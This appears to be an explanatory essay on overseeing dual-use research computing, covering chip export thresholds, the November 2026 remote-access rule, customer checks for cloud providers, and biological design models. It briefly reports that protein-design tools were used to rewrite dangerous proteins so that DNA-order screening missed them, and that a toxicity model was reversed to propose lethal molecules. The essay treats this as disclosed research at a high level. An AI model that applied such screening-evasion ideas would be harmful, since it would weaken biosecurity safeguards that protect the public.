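# Surveillance and access controls on computing for dual-use research

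## What dual-use computing is and how it can be overseen

Dual-use research is research whose results or methods can be used for peaceful purposes or to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus escapes the immune system helps people who make vaccines, but could also help someone who wants a vaccine to fail. Scientists now do much of this work on computers, where they simulate, predict and design before they build anything. Dual-use computing is the computing done as part of this research. Governments, universities and the owners of large computers oversee it in several ways, from export licences for chips to checks on synthetic DNA orders.

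The definition of dual-use research has changed over time. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, gives the 2012 US definition: life-science research that scientists could reasonably expect to produce knowledge that others could directly and dangerously misuse. In practice, federal oversight covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A researcher can check a list quickly, but a list leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. Sam Weiss Evans raised this objection in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), using an example that involved no pathogens. Researchers at a drug company had built AI models to predict toxicity. While preparing a conference talk, they reversed the search to favour toxic molecules, and in under six hours they had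 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX.

Evans wanted governance to treat all research as dual use. Taken literally, that gives overseers no guidance on where to focus. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the older rules in July 2026, takes a middle course. It defines dangerous work by its likely outcome, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, regardless of the organism.

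### Three examples

Engineers use supercomputers to calculate how air moves around buildings. *A Review of HPC-Accelerated CFD in National Security and Defense* (2025) includes among its security uses a physics simulation of how a hazardous agent would drift through a city, run fast enough to guide people on the ground within minutes or hours. An attacker could use the same equations and street map to work out where to release the agent.

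In protein design, one AI model proposes a shape for a new protein, another finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and scientists filter the candidates before testing a few in the laboratory. These tools are biological AI models, which learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. Researchers have used them to design vaccines and small proteins that bind to a target and block it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also describes a harmful use. Researchers used protein-design tools to rewrite known dangerous proteins, and the software that DNA suppliers use to flag dangerous orders often missed the new versions. The researchers disclosed the weakness, and revised software caught far more of the rewritten proteins.

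Training a large AI model has no single scientific purpose. A developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a general system, and the same training that enables it to help a virologist also enables it to help a poisoner. Chan and colleagues note that in a 2025 test of specialised laboratory questions, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the added risk to such systems joining up stages of work that used to need different people, from searching the literature to planning experiments and running laboratory robots. This example also now overlaps with protein design, since Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has designed working protein binders on its own.

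How much this helps a would-be attacker depends on the task, and so far it helps most with work done on a computer. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve how well novices completed laboratory work. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with such models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

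Dual-use computing produces information. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records a workshop comment by Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology that protein designs are "really just generating hypotheses that are on a computer" until somebody makes them. Turning the information into a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill, and each of those gives an overseer another chance to step in.

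### Before use, and during it

Access controls are rules or mechanisms that determine, before use, who may use a machine, model or dataset. Examples include export licences and committees that approve applications for sensitive data. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing information about use, either during or after it, for instance by logging every job on a supercomputer and having an analyst read the log.

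Only access control can stop a harmful calculation from starting. This matters because the product is often a file that a user can copy in seconds, and an overseer who notices an hour later cannot get it back. Access control can also work without anyone looking at the research itself. But the decision rests on what the overseer knows at the time about the applicant's identity, employer and stated intentions. A scientist who passes every check may later change aims or have a password stolen. This is why Chan and colleagues worry about insiders, who can get around both the checks and the monitoring.

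Monitoring can detect a change in behaviour that no application form would have predicted. It also leaves a record that investigators can use after an incident to work out who ran what. But someone who can interpret the logs has to read them, and by then the work is under way.

Surveillance and access controls depend on each other. A log can't reliably show who used a system if nobody verified the name on the account, and suspicious activity in the log gives the overseer grounds to close the account. Both also require the user's work to pass through a system the overseer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own computer, and the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

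### One project, five points of control

An overseer can apply controls to the chips, computing time, software or model, data, and output. These controls could affect, for example, a university virologist who wants to design a small protein that sticks to the surface of an influenza virus and keeps it out of human cells.

Dual-use computing research requires processors, and governments license exports of the most advanced ones, which they usually identify by performance thresholds. Even with a licence, the seller knows little about where a chip goes after the sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume the final user can be verified after the sale but don't provide a way to do it. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own calculations and stop at a limit, though these still need years of development.

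None of this is likely to affect the virologist, because her project is too small. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, took eight graphics processors four weeks and would cost about $10,000. GPT-4, the strongest language model at the time, reportedly cost $63 million to train. Some biological models have grown a great deal since then (the genome model Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs), but the virologist only needs to run a finished model, which takes much less computing than training one.

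A researcher without her own cluster can apply for hours at a national supercomputing centre or rent them from a cloud company. Both are compute providers, organisations that let others use their computers. She has remote access, which means she runs programs on the provider's machines over a network. The provider can carry out a customer check before opening her account, limit her hours and cut her off.

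Controls on remote access reach people whom controls on chip shipments miss. A company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026).

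**The software or model.** The virologist now chooses a design tool. Its developer may have published the weights, may admit only vetted users (trusted access), or may keep the model on its own servers and let users send requests over the network. She can probably find a tool to download. In an analysis of 57 leading biological tools, cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. If she downloads one of these, its developer cannot control how she uses it.

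A researcher studying how a virus evades antibodies needs the structure of the viral protein, which is public. She might also want laboratory measurements showing which mutations help the virus do this, and those are more sensitive. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a governance framework for new dual-use pathogen data, enforced by a neutral body. The framework would not cover existing data. Developers can also withhold data from a model, as the makers of Evo 2 did with the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Withholding data makes the work slower and harder for a capable user, but does not prevent it if the same data exist elsewhere.

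The project's final output is a file of protein sequences. To test the best candidates, the virologist orders DNA that encodes them. A careful supplier verifies her identity and compares each sequence with known hazards, and her influenza blocker should pass. If the file had described a toxin, this screening might have caught it regardless of which chip, machine or model she had used. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking US lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

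American research policy also focuses mainly on the output of computing. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals. The policy does apply once a proposal includes a plan to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The virologist would not breach the ban just by using her model to predict which mutations would defeat her protein. But if she then asked for federal money to build an influenza virus with those mutations, she could be proposing what the policy calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund.

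### Who does the overseeing

The supercomputing centre knows the virologist's name and how many hours she used, and it can see which processors ran, how much power they drew and how much data crossed the network. These records are metadata, meaning information about a workload (the programs a user runs) rather than the code and data inside it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that providers can probably use such records to recognise the training of a very large AI model and estimate how much computing it used. Providers cannot tell what data went into the training without looking at the customer's code or files. Power use is especially imprecise evidence because, as Ansari notes, it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a simulation of the climate or of moving molecules. To the provider, the influenza project would look like a modest job from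 a biology department.

A model developer sees much more, provided the model stays on its servers, where the developer can record every request and answer. If the virologist downloaded her copy, the developer sees nothing. A developer can train a chatbot to decline a dangerous request, but most protein models work on sequences and structures, with no conversation in which a user might mention a purpose. Oversight of these models therefore has to come from outside the model.

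A university can see little of what a scientist does on a rented computer, but it knows the scientist, her laboratory and her reasons for the work. The US policy relies on that knowledge. It requires scientists who apply for federal life-science money to state in writing whether their work could become dangerous gain-of-function research. Universities whose federally funded work has that potential must set up a review body of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. A separate national panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

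Governments can compel the other parties to check, record and report, and they have intelligence that companies and universities lack, but they can see little of the computing directly. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for the computing behind large AI models and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Funders, DNA suppliers and journals also oversee parts of the work. Journals do so unevenly. Many editors voluntarily assess the dual-use implications of manuscripts, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), but there is no international standard for doing so.

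### Open and closed societies

What happens to all this information depends partly on the country. In an open society, independent courts, press and scientists can challenge those who watch, which they cannot do in a closed one. Most countries fall somewhere in between. Signs of openness include whether a judge has ever halted a surveillance programme, whether a newspaper could report on one without being punished, whether a compute provider can contest an official demand for a customer's files, and whether a scientist who loses access to a machine can learn why and appeal. A country may be open in some of these ways and not in others. For example, it may have strong courts but run monitoring programmes so secret that nobody knows to sue.

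A society's openness is separate from whether its software is open source, since even a closed society can publish its AI models for anyone to download. An open society can keep weapons research secret, but it permits argument about that secrecy. During the Cold War, when concern grew that published American research would help the Soviet missile programme, a committee of the US National Academies studied the question and concluded in 1982 that openly demonstrated scientific achievement offered better security than secrecy did.

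Overseers of dual-use computing have to protect security, privacy and research freedom, which can conflict. Security requires keeping the means of mass harm away from people who would use them. Privacy means researchers and companies can keep their code, data and unfinished ideas from those who run or inspect the machines. Research freedom means scientists can choose their questions, get the tools they need and share what they find.

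## Deciding which computing to control

An overseer who wants to control only some computing needs a way to choose which. The overseer can control any machine above a set speed, or control research on dangerous subjects, whatever machine it runs on. The United States does both. It licenses exports of fast chips based on their performance, and it reviews federally funded biology based on its subject.

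A computer's speed is much easier to check than the subject of the research it will be used for. An exporter can read the speed off a specification sheet without asking what the buyer plans to calculate, and two officials with the same sheet should reach the same answer. Judging the subject takes someone who understands the science and can see the work. But speed is only a proxy for danger, and computers keep getting faster.

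### Export limits in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials worked out the figure from the hardware's design, so it described how fast a computer could run in principle, which could be well above its speed on a real program. In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the level at which most exports needed a licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, sets out the scheme:

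| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Countries such as Russia and China | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 MTOPS for buyers linked to the military or to weapons of mass destruction |
| 4 | Countries the US classed as terrorist | Exports essentially prohibited |

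Under these rules an American company could send a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese weather office without a licence, but not to a Chinese missile designer. The exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had. Some officials and manufacturers told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this, particularly in China.

Approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, US companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, which gave officials ten days to object.

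The administration had relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It argued that once a model had been on open sale for about two years, its first owners would start replacing it and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines. Buyers could also add processors to a computer they had bought below the limit, or connect many ordinary computers to work on one problem (clustering).

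GAO found no empirical evidence for the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The Stanford study had not calculated what control would cost. It suggested that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines, a range too wide to base a limit on. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study treated everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable. GAO's own market survey suggested that control was feasible. American manufacturers dominated foreign sales, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and Russia, China and India built few machines of their own. Government agencies also could not show GAO a case in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer.

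GAO was probably right about the market in 1998, but ordinary computers soon exceeded the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by surrounding it with tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. The government kept raising the limit for countries such as China and Russia, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

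### Speed and military use

A limit that rose every year could still make sense if military work began at some level of performance. GAO looked for such a level and reported in a companion study, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), that the executive branch had studied the question only for nuclear weapons. Officials had no information on how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

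Even for nuclear weapons there was no single answer. A June 1998 Energy Department study found that the value of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, above all, on whether its designers had good data from past tests:

- A new nuclear state would probably build a simple weapon, and personal computers were adequate for designing one.
- India and Pakistan had both tested weapons in May 1998. With the new data they could perhaps make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.
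- China stood to gain the most, especially if a ban on testing left it dependent on simulation.
- Russia would gain less because it had already tested so many weapons.

The same computer could therefore be very useful to one weapons programme and add little to another.

Commerce came close to conceding that no performance level separates military from civil use. It told GAO that many national security applications ran well enough on "uncontrollable low-level technology" and that computers were not a choke point for military production. But it was defending its decision to relax the limits, and when GAO asked for the research behind these statements, Commerce cited only the Stanford study. The Defense Department, by contrast, listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

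Both departments could be right. Fast computers help an advanced military, and slow ones are enough for a good deal of weapons work. If so, a performance limit can slow the most demanding projects but not the others.

### From computers to AI chips

BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, applied the same approach to AI in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It revised the restrictions a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then the main unit has been total processing performance, or TPP:

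TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

The chip's maker supplies the peak speed, and BIS uses whichever number length gives the highest score. Multiplying the speed by the number length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different kind of arithmetic, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores roughly 15,800 whether the calculation uses its speed on 16-bit numbers (about 990 trillion operations per second) or on 8-bit numbers (about 1,980 trillion).

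Exporters need a licence to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more. When BIS introduced that limit, it was meant for specialist equipment but, as with the Power Mac, also covered a consumer product, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

This kind of chip limit applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, but a customer can rent a chip without moving it. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

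Chinese companies may have rented chips this way on a very large scale. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese users could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If the reports are accurate, renting would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

In January 2026, BIS dealt with a small part of the problem by requiring buyers in China who receive certain chips under licence to check their own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

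**Who needs a licence.** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still controls the chips and does not directly license the rental of computing. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. BIS reviews applications case by case.

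The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese AI company. The operator then needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips.

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. A start-up in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai would be covered, even if all its staff and computers were in Singapore. A French company would not be covered just because it employed a Chinese scientist.

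This test depends on who the customer is and mostly ignores what the customer is computing. The exception is commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. BIS exempted these because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer is running, which it cannot learn from the number of chips.

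**How much computing counts.** The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 760 H100 chips, which score 15,800 each. Nvidia's newer B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. As chips improve, the amount of computing that a customer can rent below the threshold stays the same, but it takes fewer chips, costs less and is easier to find, which is how the limits of the 1990s became outdated.

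**Linked data centres.** Without a rule on linking, an operator could give a Chinese customer 500 H100s in one building and 500 in another, and stay below the threshold in both. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. This addresses a modern form of clustering, but it also affects companies that aren't trying to evade controls, since large cloud providers routinely connect their sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve covered customers from the rest.

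Data centres that were already providing this much computing to covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Because this is an interim final rule, it applies in the meantime, and BIS may change it afterwards. Many of the comments are likely to be about the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

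BIS now also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The legal basis is not entirely settled. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were lawful "contestable", and companies had relied for years on the agency's advice that its rules did not cover cloud computing.

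### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule works through exports, so it appears not to cover chips that never left the United States. It may therefore not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in an American data centre, even though the same rental in Malaysia would require a licence.

The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this by amending the law that gives BIS its powers, so that the agency could control remote access to chips whether or not anyone had exported them. The House of Representatives has passed its version, H.R. 2683. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS reviewed the two bills.

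The Senate bill would reach more customers than the headquarters test does. It covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, organisations located or headquartered there, and people under those countries' jurisdiction. It would cover a German company's subsidiary in Beijing, for example, because the subsidiary is located in China.

The bills differ on which services to control:

- **Infrastructure as a service** means renting the machines themselves. The Senate bill covers only this.
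- **Platform as a service** means that the provider manages the machines while the customer uses them to build or train something. IAPS want the Senate to add it, because otherwise a customer could avoid the law by training the same model on a managed service.
- **Software as a service** means using a finished program over a network. The House bill appears to cover this too.

The House version could therefore give BIS power over who uses American AI models, as well as who rents American chips. The Commerce Secretary has already tried to use that kind of power, in a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on rules about military and intelligence users. IAPS found it unclear whether those rules apply when a foreigner uses a model over the internet without receiving its weights, though Anthropic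 shut off access anyway. IAPS argues that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do in such cases. If the bill is written too broadly, ordinary software services could come under the same power.

### Biological models and computing thresholds

BIS chose its threshold with large, general AI models in mind. Biological models usually need far less computing. A protein model learns one kind of task from fairly specialised data, whereas a large language model learns from text on almost every subject. A biological model can also be much smaller and still be useful to a scientist.

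In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report the training of any AI model that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The 2023 thresholds were based on the total number of operations in a training run, while TPP measures how many operations the chips can do each second. A developer with a small cluster could reach the 2023 threshold by running it for long enough, but under the November 2026 rule the same cluster can run for years without reaching the limit.

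The two can be compared with a rough calculation. Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s, about the most that the November rule allows without a licence, and gets 40% of their theoretical speed. Multiplying 760 chips by 990 trillion operations per second and by 0.4 gives about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> per day.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
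|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding model | At most 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Less than a day |
| 2023 threshold for biological models | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 4 days |
| Evo 2, a genome model | About 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 12 weeks |
| 2023 threshold for other models | 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10 years |

The figure for RoseTTAFold is deliberately high. It assumes the developers ran eight H100s at full speed for four weeks, when they used older, slower chips. The figure for Evo 2 comes from a common rule of thumb that multiplies six operations by the model's 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and by the roughly nine trillion DNA bases in its training data.

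The November threshold looks reasonable for general AI models, since a company that stayed below it would need more than a decade to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the same company could train a model on the scale of Evo 2 in about three months, and a model like RoseTTAFold in less than a day.

The lower threshold of 2023 would have covered Evo 2 but not RoseTTAFold. It also applied only to training, not to running a finished model, which a scientist can do on one or two chips. Adapting a model to new data, as researchers did when they trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, usually takes much less computing than building it.

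A threshold low enough to cover nearly every biological model would also cover much of the computing in other sciences. A job that uses eight graphics processors for four weeks is normal for a university laboratory. Someone would have to review all the similar jobs in astronomy, chemistry and climate research, almost none of which could help anyone build a weapon.

The 2023 order avoided some of this by considering subject as well as performance. Its lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a general model that had learned a lot of biology would be subject to the higher threshold, even if it was more useful to an attacker than a specialised one.

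### Drawing the line by subject

Governments can instead decide which computing to control by the subject of the research, regardless of the computer's size. US policy on dual-use biology took this approach for most of the past decade, using a short list of agents and experiments that all involved laboratory work.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, but its binding requirements still concerned research with actual biological agents. The policy encouraged institutions, but did not require them, to oversee purely computational research that could lead to models directly enabling someone to design a dangerous new pathogen or toxin.

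The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, the policy on high-risk life sciences research, came out in July 2026. It applies to computational work only if the proposal includes a plan to make the agent or the project involves an "entity of concern".

There is a good case for waiting to review a design until someone plans to build it. Most designs never leave the computer, many would not work, and reviewing them all would take up the time of the few people qualified to do it. A plan to build something is also much easier to recognise than a dangerous idea, because a funder can read in the proposal which agent the scientist wants to make and what it is supposed to do.

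The argument against this is that the design may be the hard part, and people other than the designer can use it. A scientist could publish a dangerous sequence without planning to build it, and somebody else could then build it without applying for federal money. Federal grant review would not cover the second person, though DNA suppliers might still stop the order if they screen it and recognise the sequence.

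Defining what to control is also harder for computational work than for laboratory work. A virologist who proposes to infect animals with an altered virus can usually say in advance what might go wrong, but someone running a design program may not know what it will produce until it has finished. A list of forbidden agents does not solve this problem, and a definition based on likely outcomes depends on scientists being able to predict those outcomes and willing to report them.

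Some dangerous computing falls outside both kinds of control. The drug-company researchers who reversed their search to find toxic molecules used the company's own server. No export threshold would have applied to a computer of that size, and a biology policy would not have covered the work because the researchers were designing chemicals.

Both 2026 US rules address these difficulties by relying partly on who is involved. BIS asks where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and the biology policy restricts computational work with an entity of concern. A data centre or university can apply either test without understanding the research, provided it can find out who its customer or partner really is.

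## Checking who uses the machines

Compute providers can check their customers the way banks do. An American bank has to identify its customers, find out who owns a business that opens an account, look more closely at risky customers, keep monitoring them and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing.

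### The steps of a check

Suppose a biotechnology start-up asks a cloud provider for several hundred chips to train a protein model. The provider first checks that the start-up exists. It collects the start-up's legal name, registered address, proof of incorporation, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It then compares these details with a government company register, because a customer can forge its own documents.

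The provider then finds out who owns the start-up, since the person signing the contract may be acting for someone else. Egan and Heim use the American banking definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If five investors hold 20% each, the provider may not have to identify any of them, unless one also runs the company.

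Next, the provider checks these names against government lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip exporters search five sets of lists, including the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. This search will miss a company that isn't on the lists but belongs to one that is.

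BIS tried to deal with this in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule applied the restrictions on certain listed companies to any foreign company they owned at least half of, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Shares held by different listed companies count together, so if one owned 30% of the start-up and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the start-up. The government's combined screening list does not show such affiliates, and an exporter can break the rule unintentionally, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025) points out.

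BIS suspended the rule about six weeks after it took effect, following trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule concerns exports, but a cloud company trying to trace owners would have the same practical difficulties. Another law firm, Parker Poe (2026), found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across several lists, and that European privacy law and Chinese anti-sanctions law might prohibit a company from obtaining the ownership data at all.

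The provider also asks what the computing is for and compares the answer with the customer's business, using company filings and annual reports. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing. They rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, because an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it, and that of the fuller check of identity and ownership as medium. Both ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

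A provider often cannot confirm a customer's stated purpose by looking at the work. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

Finally, the provider has to repeat the check, because companies change owners and small projects grow. Egan and Heim suggest repeating it when a customer buys more computing than its project should need, or when a customer that said it would only run a finished model appears to be training one. The timing of repeat checks is unsettled in banking too. In November 2026 the Treasury's financial-crime office proposed changing how often banks must collect ownership information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

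### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim would require the full check only for customers using about as much computing as it took to train the largest AI models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The government would review this threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

A provider can work out a customer's total operations without looking at any code, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations if it knows the speed of the chip. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, or 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup>. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access.

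Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less computing and the leading AI developers use far more. A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team anyway, so the provider would have time to check that customer.

The provider would keep records of whom it had accepted and refused. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The profile might include companies that are on the Entity List, have unclear funding, or have strong links to a country of concern. One possible sign of such a link is a director with a current post at a research institution there. That would describe many ordinary scientists, so it makes sense for a match to lead to a report rather than an automatic refusal.

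The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. This is an advantage of renting chips over selling them, because a provider can cut off access at any time but nobody can recall a chip that has gone abroad.

Egan and Heim also want the government to fine providers that deliberately ignore the scheme. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

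Egan and Heim's threshold, like the November 2026 one, is too high to catch most biological models. They knew that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but thought that monitoring every model would produce too much information to be useful, and left the smaller models to other safeguards.

### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

The US government had been working on a broader requirement since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended this to foreign resellers and required reports on the training of large models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

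On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would need a written programme for identifying foreign customers, and would have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict access for particular foreign customers or whole countries, according to the National Law Review.

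Egan and Heim's full check would have applied to a handful of AI developers, but the proposed rule set no minimum amount of computing for identity checks. It covered free and trial accounts, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it also covered services that have little to do with research, such as those that translate website names into network addresses. A student in Brazil who opened a free trial account to learn programming would have had to prove who she was. An American student might have had to as well, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked.

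The comment period closed in April 2024, but the rule never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The reports on AI training lost their original basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the identity checks were based on Trump's own order from 2021.

BIS has since made some customer checks a condition of selling chips. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does this for buyers in China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The rule also requires the exporter to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule gives data centres in other countries a reason to check their largest customers too.

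A data centre in Shanghai has to check its customers to buy H200s, but no general rule requires a cloud company in Virginia to check the customers it rents them to. The Virginia company still has to obey sanctions law. Avellar and Grunewald note that it may also need a licence if it knows it is helping to train an AI model for a weapons programme in a country under a US arms embargo.

### Public supercomputing centres

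A cloud company can accept a customer who pays and passes its checks without learning much about the customer's project. A public supercomputing centre has less computing time than researchers want, so it usually asks them to explain in writing how they would use it.

Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, belongs to SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research. The Dutch Research Council evaluates applications for large amounts of computing time, and SURF handles those for small amounts. Some users get time through other routes, such as contracts with their institutions, European programmes or investment in the machine.

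A provider can learn much more from a research proposal than from a company registration. The proposal sets out the question, the method and the people involved, and a scientist can judge whether they fit together. But reviewers mainly assess whether the project deserves scarce computing time. A proposal to study how a virus evades immunity might score very well without anyone considering misuse, unless the form included a question about it.

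### How SURF might allocate a quantum computer

Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop (2026), in *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*, looked at how a public centre could decide who gets to use a quantum computer. Their example was a 16-qubit machine that SURF was due to host in 2026 (qubits are the quantum equivalent of bits). A machine that small is no threat to modern encryption, though a large enough one could be, so SURF could work out its rules before much depended on them.

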